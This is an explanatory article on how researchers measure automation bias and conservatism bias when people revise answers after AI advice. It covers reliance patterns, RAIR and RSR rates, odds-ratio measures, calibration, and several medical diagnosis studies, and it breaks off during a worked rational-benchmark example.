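# Automation bias and conservatism bias in experiments where people revise answers after AI advice

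## The experiment and the two biases

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt an automated system's advice when one should have refused it. Conservatism bias is the tendency to move too little towards advice that one should have taken. The term "automation bias" comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and "conservatism bias" comes from laboratory work on probability in the 1960s. Psychologists and computer scientists now use these terms for the two ways a person can go wrong with AI advice. They often look for both biases in experiments where a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own.

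The two biases matter because many institutions show a person an AI's answer and let that person make the final decision, as when a doctor reads a scan. This helps only if the person takes the good advice and rejects the bad. Some researchers hope that an AI can make this easier by stating how confident it is in each answer. If that confidence is well calibrated, meaning roughly that the AI is right as often as its confidence implies, people should follow its advice when the advice deserves to be followed and keep their own answers when it doesn't, and both biases should shrink. Whether they do depends a good deal on how one measures them, and the measures all start from what happens in a single trial.

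### One trial

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues ran a fairly simple version of the experiment. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles from an intelligence test by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and from an Italian mathematics website.

A participant sees a puzzle with five possible answers, picks one as their initial decision, and rates their certainty from 1 ("Not at all confident") to 4 ("Totally confident"). They then see the same puzzle again with the AI's answer and a short Italian phrase indicating that the system is highly, moderately or slightly confident. The participant makes a final decision by confirming or changing their first answer, and can also revise their certainty rating. They rate how useful the advice was before moving on to the next puzzle. Researchers call this a human-first design because the person must commit to an answer before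 the advice appears.

Fregosi and colleagues wrote the advice in advance, including the answers and confidence phrases, instead of using a real AI, a method known as Wizard of Oz. They made the advice right on exactly 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided, and blind guessing among five options would get 20% right. The advice was therefore much better than most participants' own answers, and many of those initial decisions were probably close to guesses.

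Every participant saw the same puzzles with the same advice in the same order. This gave the experimenters control, but it also meant that each puzzle always came with the same kind of advice. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have mixed the effects of difficulty and learning with those of the advice. They also kept wrong or misleadingly confident advice out of the first three puzzles so that participants would not dismiss the system at the start.

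### Why the first answer matters

Suppose a radiologist's final readings match an AI's on 80 scans out of 100. She might have read all 80 that way before seeing the AI's answers, in which case the AI changed nothing. Or she might have agreed with it on 50 at first and changed her reading to match on another 30. The agreement rate is 80% either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires a record of her first readings.

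In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Practitioners and AI agreed at rates of up to 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely between studies. The researchers argue that neither agreement rates nor counts of changed answers are enough to measure influence, since the counts mix good changes with bad ones. They also treat a change in a person's certainty as influence, even when the answer stays the same. Comparing answers alone would miss the benefit to a doctor who was unsure of a correct diagnosis and became sure of it after the AI agreed.

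The initial decision still only approximates what the person would have decided without the AI. Participants in the Italian study looked at every puzzle twice, and people can change their answers on a second look even without advice. The study had no comparison group that saw each puzzle twice without advice, so it could not measure how often this happens.

### Eight patterns

In each trial, the initial decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations, or reliance patterns.

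| | Initial decision | AI advice | Final decision | What happened | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | Person keeps an answer that the AI supports | |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | Person drops a right answer although the AI supports it | |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | Person holds out against bad advice | |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong | Person gives up a right answer after bad advice | **automation bias** |
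| 5 | wrong | right | right | Person takes good advice | |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | Person stays wrong despite good advice | **conservatism bias** |
| 7 | wrong | wrong | right | Person finds the right answer without the AI's help | |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Person was wrong, and stays wrong | |

The metric for each bias compares the marked pattern with its counterpart that has a better outcome. Fregosi and colleagues compare pattern 4 with pattern 3 for automation bias, and pattern 6 with pattern 5 for conservatism bias, as ratios of odds. Campagner and colleagues use the same four patterns in their measures but call the second bias "self-anchoring". They call pattern 5 "beneficial over-reliance", which is an odd name because "over-reliance" implies excess, even though the reliance turns out well. Fregosi and colleagues write the three parts of each pattern in the reverse of the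 order used here, with the final decision first.

Neither metric counts patterns 7 and 8, which excludes some cases of automation bias in the ordinary sense. Because each puzzle has five options, a participant can start with one wrong answer, see the AI recommend a different wrong answer, and switch to it. They have adopted advice they should have refused, but the trial falls under pattern 8 and does not count. Pattern 4 has a smaller problem, also due to the number of options. It would also include someone who abandons a right answer for a third option that the AI never suggested.

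If participants in the main study began about as accurately as those in the pilot, and if the puzzles with bad advice were as hard as the rest, then each person initially answered only about two or three of the ten puzzles with bad advice correctly. The automation bias figure is based on those two or three puzzles, while the conservatism figure is based on the seven or eight puzzles per person where the advice was right and the initial answer was wrong. The experiment therefore provides much more evidence about refusing good advice than about falling for bad advice.

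### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

The people who first studied automation bias defined it more broadly than pattern 4. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights in "glass" cockpits, where electronic displays replace dials. They looked for two kinds of error that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't announce it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it, or even though other instruments contradict it.

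In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with students instead of pilots. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified simulator, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong or silent, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

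The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without an aid missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though they remembered when asked afterwards that the instruments were reliable.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses to 84 for the others. An aid can therefore be worth having even if automation bias is severe when it fails. In a second experiment, Skitka tested some remedies. Neither a second crew member nor an on-screen reminder to verify made any difference, and telling students that they must check every directive had no reliable effect. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did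 not reduce omission errors.

Omission errors have no place in the human-first trial, because there the AI always offers an answer. What survives is the commission error, and it survives in a changed form. Skitka's students had the truth in front of them on a gauge. Someone working on a logic puzzle has only their own reasoning, which they may have good grounds to doubt. The experimenter knows that the advice was wrong. The participant could not look that up, and whether they really *should* have refused it is a harder question than it was in the simulator. (Measures that compare people's revisions with what the evidence justified are an attempt to deal with this.)

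Most human-first experiments now use a definition of automation bias that reached them through medical research. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed research on automation bias in health care in 2012 and published their own experiment in 2014. They counted a case as automation bias when a clinician reached the right answer, saw incorrect advice from a decision-support system, and changed to a wrong answer (pattern 4). This definition is narrower than the cockpit definition, and the cases it covers are much easier to count.

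Outside the laboratory, the term "automation bias" is used more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses it for over-reliance on an automated system, including reliance that persists despite contradictory information. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes it similarly, as a tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny. Neither description requires the person to have started with the right answer, so switching from one wrong answer to another would count.

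### Conservatism, from chips in a bag

Conservatism bias is the tendency to revise a belief less than the evidence warrants. The concept originally had nothing to do with machines. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) asked people to revise probabilities as evidence came in, and compared the revisions with those prescribed by Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. People usually revised in the right direction, but not far enough.

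The best-known illustration of conservatism bias comes from the psychologist Ward Edwards. There are two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue, the other 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight draws are red and four are blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red bag?

The sum is easiest in the form that Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, recommended for practical use:

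new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag, and a blue chip 3/7 times as probable, so each blue chip cancels one red. Eight reds and four blues leave a surplus of four reds. The odds start at 1 to 1, and the four reds multiply them by (7/3)⁴, giving odds of about 29.6 to 1, or a probability of about 97%.

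Most people said something like 70%. A single red chip would justify that answer, since it moves the odds from 1 to 1 to 7 to 3, so people who gave it revised their opinion after a surplus of four red chips only as much as they should have after one. This fits the rule of thumb Edwards gave in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), that it takes between two and five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should. He wrote that opinions changed in an orderly way, and usually in proportion to what Bayes's theorem requires, but that the change was "insufficient in amount".

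Researchers disagreed about why people fall short. Edwards thought that people understand each piece of evidence well enough but combine the pieces badly. In the 1966 report, he proposed having people judge how strongly each item of evidence favoured each hypothesis and having a computer multiply those judgments together. Others suspected that people misjudge the individual chips or dislike giving extreme numbers.

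Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy raised a more awkward objection in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, arguing that conservatism might be an artifact of the laboratory. They pointed out that in ordinary life, successive pieces of evidence often repeat one another, sources are unreliable, and the situation may change while one is still learning about it. A sensible person therefore gets used to discounting evidence, and looks conservative when they keep doing so with a bag whose draws really are independent and accurately reported. Experiments with more realistic tasks often found less conservatism, or none. Phillips and Edwards had also found that conservatism fell as each chip became less informative. The basic finding has still held up. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (2022) describes it as "widely replicated across a variety of situations".

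Winkler and Murphy's objection applies fairly well to AI advice. Nobody told the puzzle-solvers how often the system was right, so a person used to unreliable sources may be reasonable to give its advice only modest weight. That person will still give many answers that fit pattern 6.

Edwards measured how far a belief moved, while the puzzle experiment mainly records whether an answer changed. A participant who is 90% sure of a wrong answer might see good advice and drop to 55%. Their belief has changed a lot, but they keep their answer, so the trial counts as conservatism bias. Another participant who sees the same advice might drop from 51% to 49% and switch, and that trial counts as a success even though their belief barely changed. The certainty ratings capture a little of this difference, but the four-point scale is coarse and the bias metric does not use it.

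Conservatism is easy to confuse with algorithm aversion, a term that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced in 2015 for people's reluctance to use algorithms after seeing them err. Fregosi and colleagues name algorithm aversion in their introduction as the opposite of automation bias, but then measure conservatism bias. Someone with algorithm aversion would take the same advice more readily from a person. Conservatism is a tendency to stick to one's first answer or respond too weakly to evidence, whoever supplies it. Edwards's subjects, for example, responded too weakly to evidence from poker chips, though they presumably had no aversion to the chips. Either tendency could produce the cases in the sixth row of the table. An experimenter would have to present identical advice under two labels, one human and one machine, to separate them, and in this study all the advice came from "the AI".

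### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, measured over many answers. If an AI answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence, it is well calibrated if about 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. If only 30 of the first group are right, its accuracy on that group is 60%, so it is overconfident there.

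The expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration. It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by group size. The overconfident AI has a gap of 30 percentage points for half of its answers and no gap for the rest, so its expected calibration error is 15 points.

No single answer can be well or badly calibrated. When the calibrated AI states 90% and is wrong, that doesn't count against its calibration, because five of its 50 answers at that level should be wrong. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An AI that is right half the time and states 50% on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

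Fregosi and colleagues start from the ordinary definition of calibration, then apply the term to individual puzzles. Advice counts as calibrated when it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated when it is right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Of the 20 puzzles, eight had calibrated advice, seven had miscalibrated advice, and five had advice given with moderate confidence. Every participant saw all three kinds, mixed together. They therefore dealt with a single AI whose confidence matched its accuracy on only some puzzles, rather than with a well-calibrated AI followed by a badly calibrated one.

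That is closer to a manipulation of metacognitive sensitivity, as Fregosi and colleagues partly acknowledge when they equate miscalibrated scores with what cognitive psychologists call poor metacognitive sensitivity. It also makes their calibrated advice better than calibration alone could make it, because on those eight puzzles every right answer had high confidence and every wrong answer had low confidence. A developer who could identify wrong answers this reliably could withhold them instead of showing them with a low confidence label.

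## Measuring bias by counting helpful and harmful revisions

The most direct way to measure the two biases is to count how often people revise their answers for better and for worse. *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) does this with the reliance patterns, treating automation bias as the AI's harmful influence and "algorithm appreciation" as its helpful influence. Campagner and colleagues extended the approach in 2026. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023) measures revisions in a similar way, with two rates that other researchers now use widely.

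If a doctor has the right diagnosis, sees a wrong one from an AI and switches, her patient is worse off because of the AI, however sensible her reasons were. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how often this happens. Counting such cases requires only her first answer, the advice, her final answer and the correct answer. Researchers don't have to ask how much she trusted the system. They also don't have to work out what she should have believed, which they must do if they compare her with a rational agent, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) do in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Campagner and colleagues prefer observable behaviour to reported trust or satisfaction because they think it gives more objective and reproducible results.

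A hospital can also use counts of helpful and harmful revisions to choose a remedy, which it couldn't do from a single accuracy figure. Campagner and colleagues suggest telling doctors more about how well the system performs if they mostly reject good advice, and showing them how uncertain the AI is if they mostly follow bad advice.

### Switch fraction, RAIR and RSR

Suppose a doctor looks at 200 X-rays and says whether each one shows a fracture, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. On 80, her first answer matches the AI's, and she keeps it. On another 60, her first answer is right and the AI is wrong. She changes 20 of these answers and keeps 40. On the last 60, her first answer is wrong and the AI is right. She corrects 15 of these and keeps 45.

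The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to match the AI's. The doctor disagreed with the AI 120 times and switched 35 times, so her switch fraction is 29%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to initial disagreements.

The trouble with the switch fraction is that it adds the doctor's 20 harmful switches to her 15 helpful ones. A colleague who made 35 helpful switches and no harmful ones would have the same 29%. Schemmer and colleagues separate the two with these rates, whose definitions *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

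RAIR = wrong answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong answers that met right advice

RSR = right answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right answers that met wrong advice

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The doctor's RAIR is 15/60, or 0.25, and her RSR is 40/60, or 0.67. Subtracting each from 1 gives the rates of the two failures. When the AI contradicted her, she kept three quarters of her wrong answers and gave up a third of her right ones.

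These measures are now common but not universal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on decisions with AI, counted ten studies that used RAIR, nine that used RSR and eight that used the switch fraction. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, a measure that cannot separate the two biases.

Researchers also use the same names for slightly different things. Campagner and colleagues define the switch fraction in the usual way when they review earlier work, but they also use the name for their own measure, which divides by all recommendations instead of by disagreements. The doctor scores 17.5% on that measure. Campagner and colleagues also object that Schemmer and colleagues' overall measure, "appropriateness of reliance", can only be 0 or 1. This objection seems to confuse the measure with its ideal value. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023),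 a review of research on explanations, the measure is the pair of rates (RSR; RAIR), and the pair is perfect when both equal 1. The doctor's pair is (0.67; 0.25), so the measure is not limited to 0 or 1.

Like pattern 4, RSR leaves out cases where a person switches from one wrong answer to another on the AI's advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes these cases. It defines over-reliance as the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of all those where they initially disagreed with a wrong AI answer, whether or not they were right. For yes-or-no questions this equals 1 minus RSR, because anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. With five options the two values can differ.

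### The two odds ratios

Campagner and colleagues measure the biases with odds ratios instead. Each divides the odds of the harmful pattern by the odds of its helpful counterpart, and takes both odds over all N decisions, including those where the bias could not have occurred:

automation bias = [abandoned ÷ (N − abandoned)] ÷ [kept ÷ (N − kept)]

conservatism bias = [uncorrected ÷ (N − uncorrected)] ÷ [corrected ÷ (N − corrected)]

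Here "abandoned" and "kept" are the right answers that met wrong advice, and "uncorrected" and "corrected" are the wrong answers that met right advice. For the doctor's 200 X-rays:

automation bias = (20/180) ÷ (40/160) = 0.44

conservatism bias = (45/155) ÷ (15/185) = 3.58

Now give her 200 more X-rays, all so easy that she and the AI both get them right and she never changes her mind. Neither bias could occur on any of them. Her RSR and RAIR stay exactly where they were. But N is now 400, and the odds ratios move:

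automation bias = (20/380) ÷ (40/360) = 0.47

conservatism bias = (45/355) ÷ (15/385) = 3.25

So she now appears somewhat more prone to automation bias and less prone to conservatism, although she has treated every piece of contrary advice as before. As more easy cases are added, the ratios approach 20/40 for automation bias and 45/15 for conservatism, or 0.5 and 3. If the test contained only cases where a given bias could occur, the ratio for that bias would be the square of this value, which is 0.25 for automation bias and 9 for conservatism. The same behaviour can therefore produce a conservatism score anywhere from 3 to 9, depending on the mix of cases. This matters little when comparing two groups who saw the same cases and began about equally accurate, but it matters more when comparing a study full of hard cases with one full of easy cases.

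Automation bias is 1 when the two odds are equal, which happens only when the person abandons as many right answers as they keep, giving an RSR of 0.5. Likewise, a conservatism bias of 1 means a RAIR of 0.5. Campagner and colleagues write that automation bias equals 1 if and only if RSR is 0, but at an RSR of 0 the person has kept no right answers, so the divisor in their formula is zero and the ratio has no finite value. They are correct that the ratio is 0 when RSR is 1.

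The slip matters somewhat in practice because they read a ratio below or close to 1 as no significant indication of bias. Someone could abandon 45% of the right answers that an AI contradicted and still pass that test. It is hard to see why bias should begin at half. A better comparison would be how often people drop right answers when they reconsider a question without advice, which is probably much less than half the time.

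Campagner and colleagues prefer odds ratios to RAIR and RSR for two reasons. They say odds ratios are easier to interpret than conditional rates, which is a matter of taste, though "she lost a third of her right answers" seems clearer than "0.44". They also say that using all N decisions gives a larger effective sample and can reduce uncertainty, but the worked example doesn't support this. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, uses the same ratios on a logarithmic scale, with a standard formula for their variance. By that formula, the standard error of the doctor's automation bias falls only from 0.29 to 0.28 when her test doubles in length. The odds of losing rather than keeping a right answer, which come straight from RSR, have a standard error of 0.27 on the same scale at either test length. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 60 relevant cases, and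 200 irrelevant ones barely reduce it.

### Four studies of medical diagnosis

Campagner and colleagues applied the ratios to four human-first studies, with these results:

| Study | Participants | Cases | AI accuracy | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 radiologists | 120 scans | 80% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| ECG | 21 medical professionals | 20 traces | 70% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
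| Spinal X-ray | 7 orthopaedists | 12 images | 78% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Endoscopy | 274 specialists and trainees | up to 90 video clips | 80% | 0.21 | 1.90 |

The radiologists looked for knee lesions. In half of the cases, they saw a coloured map of the image regions that the AI's answer was based on. The ECG participants classified each heartbeat trace first alone, then after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and again after reading an explanation. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not quite relevant, but participants were told that the AI had produced them. The orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures with the help of a trained image classifier. In the endoscopy study, by far the largest, participants watched each 15- to 20-second clip twice, the second time with arrows and circles marking what the AI had found.

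On these figures, refusing good advice was the bigger problem in three of the four studies, by a wide margin in the MRI study. Cabitza and colleagues reach the same overall conclusion in *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers the same studies but splits endoscopy into three. In that paper, doctors switched to the AI's answer in about 28% of disagreements, compared with 13% for the knee scans and 44% for the spinal X-rays.

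Campagner and colleagues found no significant evidence of automation bias in the endoscopy study. That is correct by their threshold, but it doesn't mean the bias was absent. The study reported an automation bias of 0.21. Because the ratio for a given behaviour always lies between the plain ratio of the two counts and its square, doctors must have lost between 17% and 31% of the right answers that the AI contradicted. Even a 17% loss is a problem worth fixing.

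By the same reasoning, the radiologists' conservatism figure of 6.94 means that they kept between 72% and 87% of the wrong answers that the AI could have corrected. Campagner and colleagues say that the radiologists overlooked correct advice too often, and recommend an information campaign about what the technology can do. That criticism may be too harsh, because the radiologists were right 79% of the time unaided and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the AI would be right in only about 52% of their disagreements, and a radiologist with no other way of telling who was right would have lost almost no accuracy by ignoring it. The ECG participants were right 56% of the time and the AI 70%, so on the same assumption the AI would be right in about 65% of disagreements, and each refusal would reduce their accuracy more on average.

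The orthopaedists did well on both measures. Their accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points after they saw the advice, compared with 1 point for the radiologists, even though the AI was less accurate than the average orthopaedist in the study. The sample is too small for this result to be very encouraging. Seven people looked at 12 images each, which gives 84 decisions, and only some of those were disagreements with the AI.

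Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The four groups add up to 314 participants, not the 330 that Campagner and colleagues state. They report an automation bias of 0.02 for the MRI study, but their lowest subgroup figure is 0.03, and a combined figure should fall within the range of its subgroups. *Calibrating Reliance* gives −2.10 for the same study on a logarithmic scale, which converts to about 0.12 if the logarithms are natural ones. That fits the subgroups much better, so 0.02 is probably an error. The ECG conservatism figure is 0.96 in one paper and about 1.22 in the other, which puts it on opposite sides of 1. Within *Calibrating Reliance*, the pooled automation bias is −1.83 in the text and −1.50 in the table, and the pooled conservatism bias is 0.56 in the text and 0.70 in the table. Despite these discrepancies, automation bias is well below 1 everywhere and conservatism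 varies enormously, but the figures are not very reliable to the second decimal place.

Conservatism bias is also hard to compare between groups of doctors. In the MRI study, the bias without the coloured maps was 6.40 for the more specialised radiologists and 3.54 for the others. The gap may reflect harder cases rather than more stubborn experts, because the conservatism ratio depends on cases a person first got wrong. Although both groups saw the same images, an expert's mistakes are likely to be on harder scans than a less experienced colleague's. A scan hard enough to mislead an expert once may well mislead them again after the AI has disagreed.

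### Why lowering one bias tends to raise the other

Suppose a person can't tell good advice from bad and follows the AI in a fixed share of disagreements. If that share is 30%, they correct 30% of their wrong answers and lose 30% of their right ones, so their RAIR is 0.30 and their RSR is 0.70. For such a person, the two always add up to 1, so if they follow the AI more often, RAIR rises and RSR falls by the same amount. They then have less conservatism bias and more automation bias, but they are no better at using advice.

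Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the general version of this argument. They distinguish how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. In their main example, an AI makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, of which seven are right, and a person follows seven of the ten. If the person picks out exactly the right ones, all ten final decisions are correct. If the person picks as badly as possible, only four are. Someone who cannot tell the difference would expect to get 58% right, by this formula:

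expected accuracy = (share followed × AI accuracy) + (share overridden × (1 − AI accuracy))

= (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58

As long as the AI is right more than half the time, this figure rises steadily with the share of advice followed. It is 50% when people follow half the advice and 70%, the AI's own accuracy, when they follow all of it. A change to the system can therefore improve decisions just by making people follow more of the advice.

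Schoeffer and colleagues considered a person who sees the question and the advice together and decides once, so their results contain no revisions. Their reasoning also applies to revisions if we look only at cases where the person's first answer and the advice disagree. The table below applies it to the 200 X-rays. The first answer was right and the advice wrong for 60 of them, and the reverse was true for another 60.

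| Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.08 | 11.96 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.37 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 70% | 2.69 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.08 | 1.00 |

In the first four rows, the person cannot tell good advice from bad, and each bias is the exact inverse of the other. The person in the last row has the same switch fraction as the person in the second row, 30%, but follows right advice far more often than wrong advice, so both biases are lower. Lowering both requires a wider gap between how often the person follows right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, because less conservatism means following more of the right advice and less automation bias means following less of the wrong advice.

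The doctor in the running example does rather badly by this standard, because she followed 33% of the wrong advice that contradicted her and 25% of the right advice. A doctor who tossed a coin to decide which advice to take would have had a slightly better record. If the doctor in the example listened to the AI more, as her conservatism bias of 3.58 alone might suggest she should, she would also lose more of her right answers.

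When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so judging whether the AI's advice is correct is the same task as judging whether one's own answer is correct. Anything that helps the person judge either answer could therefore widen the gap, such as a better sense of their own mistakes or a useful signal from the AI about its mistakes.

Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in these terms. In the first, by Liu and colleagues (2021), people who received interactive explanations followed the AI slightly more often than people who received static ones (87.9% against 85.9%). They followed wrong advice in 29.9% of all decisions, compared with 28.5% for static explanations, and rejected right advice in 9.4%, compared with 10.0%. These differences are small, but they are in the directions we would expect if people were more willing to follow the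 AI. In the second experiment, people followed the AI less when explanations highlighted gendered features than when they received no explanations. Following wrong advice fell from 21.5% to 20.7%, and rejecting right advice rose from 19.0% to 21.3%. Explanations that highlighted task-relevant features raised both errors, to 23.5% and 19.6%, so people seem to have become slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong.

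Even with a separate measure for each kind of advice, it can be hard to tell whether people chose better or just became more willing to follow the AI. *Explain To Decide* summarises Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment as finding that explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. People may have chosen better, since they changed how they treated right advice without clearly changing how they treated wrong advice. But the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest drop in RSR.

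*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) handles this ambiguity more carefully than most papers. Adding natural-language explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice into parts. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A direct test found no reliable difference between the effect of explanations on right advice and their effect on wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that people had become better at telling the two apart. People rejected wrong advice measurably less often when the advice was broken into parts.

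In the ECG study, novices' automation bias fell from 0.62 with the AI's diagnosis alone to 0.11 with the written explanation, while their conservatism rose from 0.51 to 2.27. Among experts, automation bias fell from 0.13 to 0.02 and conservatism rose from 3.80 to 8.32. The order of events may account for much of this apparent trade-off. Participants saw the explanation only after they had responded to the diagnosis, and anyone inclined to change their answer had probably done so by then. Novices changed 25% of their answers after seeing the diagnosis and about 5% after seeing the explanation.

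Orthopaedists with above-average confidence had an automation bias of 0.07 and a conservatism bias of 0.12, compared with 0.77 and 0.62 for the less confident ones. Because both biases were lower, the more confident orthopaedists were better at choosing between their own answers and the AI's. The two groups included only seven orthopaedists in total, so this comparison is more an illustration than a finding.

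### Combining the two into one score

Reducing one bias can worsen the other, so a single score for good reliance is appealing. Campagner and colleagues propose one called the appropriate reliance level. It is the share of all decisions in which a person corrected a wrong answer after right advice, kept a right answer against wrong advice, or found the right answer when both their first answer and the advice were wrong. Decisions where the person and the AI agreed also count if the person became more certain when both were right or less certain when both were wrong.

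Including certainty makes sense in principle, because advice can help without changing an answer, but changes in certainty can dominate the score. The doctor with 200 X-rays has 15 corrected answers and 40 defended ones, or 27.5% of her decisions. Suppose she and the AI were both right on the 80 X-rays where they agreed. If she was already at the top of the certainty scale for those 80, her score stays at 27.5%. If she started one step lower and moved up each time, her score is 67.5%. Her answers are identical in both cases, but she scores higher if she was initially less sure of her correct answers.

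The correction for chance has a related weakness. Campagner and colleagues calculate what people would score if their decisions were independent of the AI's, assuming that certainty is equally likely to rise or fall and never stays the same. People whose certainty doesn't change therefore tend to score below chance. Participants in three of the four medical studies did, and the radiologists scored lowest.

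Published values of the score also vary. For the ECG study, Campagner and colleagues give 0.52, while *Calibrating Reliance* gives 0.17 using the same formula. In that paper, Cabitza and colleagues propose treating a score under 0.30 as poor and one under 0.20 as needing corrective measures, so a hospital would draw opposite conclusions from the two figures. RAIR and RSR are less convenient because there are two of them, but it is much easier to see where each comes from.

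Mikhaylova, Turchi and Malizia's work-in-progress paper *How Do We Measure Over-Reliance?* (2026) rewrites existing measures of over-reliance as probabilities, mostly for yes-or-no decisions, and calculates them all on one synthetic dataset to show how they relate. The measures differ mostly in which cases they include. RSR, for example, is the probability that the final answer is right, given that the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. The switch fraction is the probability that the final answer matches the advice, given that the first answer did not. The synthetic dataset cannot show which measure best predicts harm in a clinic. The paper also supplies companion measures for the unwanted effects of attempts to reduce over-reliance. These are needed because a warning that made people reject all contrary advice, including correct advice, would score perfectly on over-reliance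 alone.

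## Measuring bias against what the evidence justified

Abandoning a right answer may have been the best choice a person could make at the time, but a researcher who counts harmful revisions treats every such case as a failure. For example, a doctor might read 70% of a certain kind of scan correctly, and an AI 90%. If their errors are unrelated, in every 100 scans there are about 27 where only the AI is right and 7 where only the doctor is. The AI is therefore right in nearly four out of five disagreements. Unless she can tell from a scan which of them is right, the doctor should follow the AI every time, which raises her accuracy from 70% to 90%.

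Her relative self-reliance (RSR) is then zero, the worst possible score, because she gives up all seven of the right answers that the AI contradicted. A colleague of equal skill who ignores the AI scores a perfect 1 but misreads 20 more scans in every 100. His record on good advice would show that he underuses the AI, but RSR, the measure meant to detect automation bias, classes her as the biased one even though she makes better decisions.

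Critics of outcome counting want to judge a decision by the information behind it. They define automation bias as giving AI advice more weight than the evidence justified, and conservatism bias as giving it less, whether or not the final answer was correct. By these definitions, the doctor's seven lost answers were bad luck, because she could have kept them only by also rejecting some of the 27 corrections. This approach is closer to what Edwards meant by conservatism, since his comparison didn't depend on which bag the chips had actually come from.

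Guo and colleagues add that the usual definitions can lead to contradictory diagnoses. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers sort the errors in some of these experiments, they attribute most of the lost accuracy to over-reliance, meaning that people accepted wrong advice. Sorting errors this way also ignores how close each decision was. Following wrong advice is a bigger mistake when the person's own answer was much more likely to be right than when the two answers were about equally likely to be right.

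### A rational benchmark

Guo and colleagues compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and then chooses between the two answers. The comparison needs a scoring rule that assigns a value to each decision. The simplest rule gives one point for a right answer, but a hospital could penalize a missed fracture several times as heavily as a false alarm.

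The doctor with 200 X-rays illustrates the calculation. As before, she and the AI were both right on the 80 where they agreed, and each was right on 60 of the other 120. After switching 35 answers, she had 135 right. How well she could have done also depends on what she could see in the X-rays. Suppose 70 of the disagreements were over blurred images, where the AI was right 50 times, and the other 50 were over sharp images, where it was right only 10 times.

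1. The baseline is the best score from always following the same source. The doctor's first answers and the AI's answers each score 140, so the baseline is 140.
2. The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score. She follows the AI on blurred images and the doctor on sharp ones, and gets 80 + 50 + 40 = 170.
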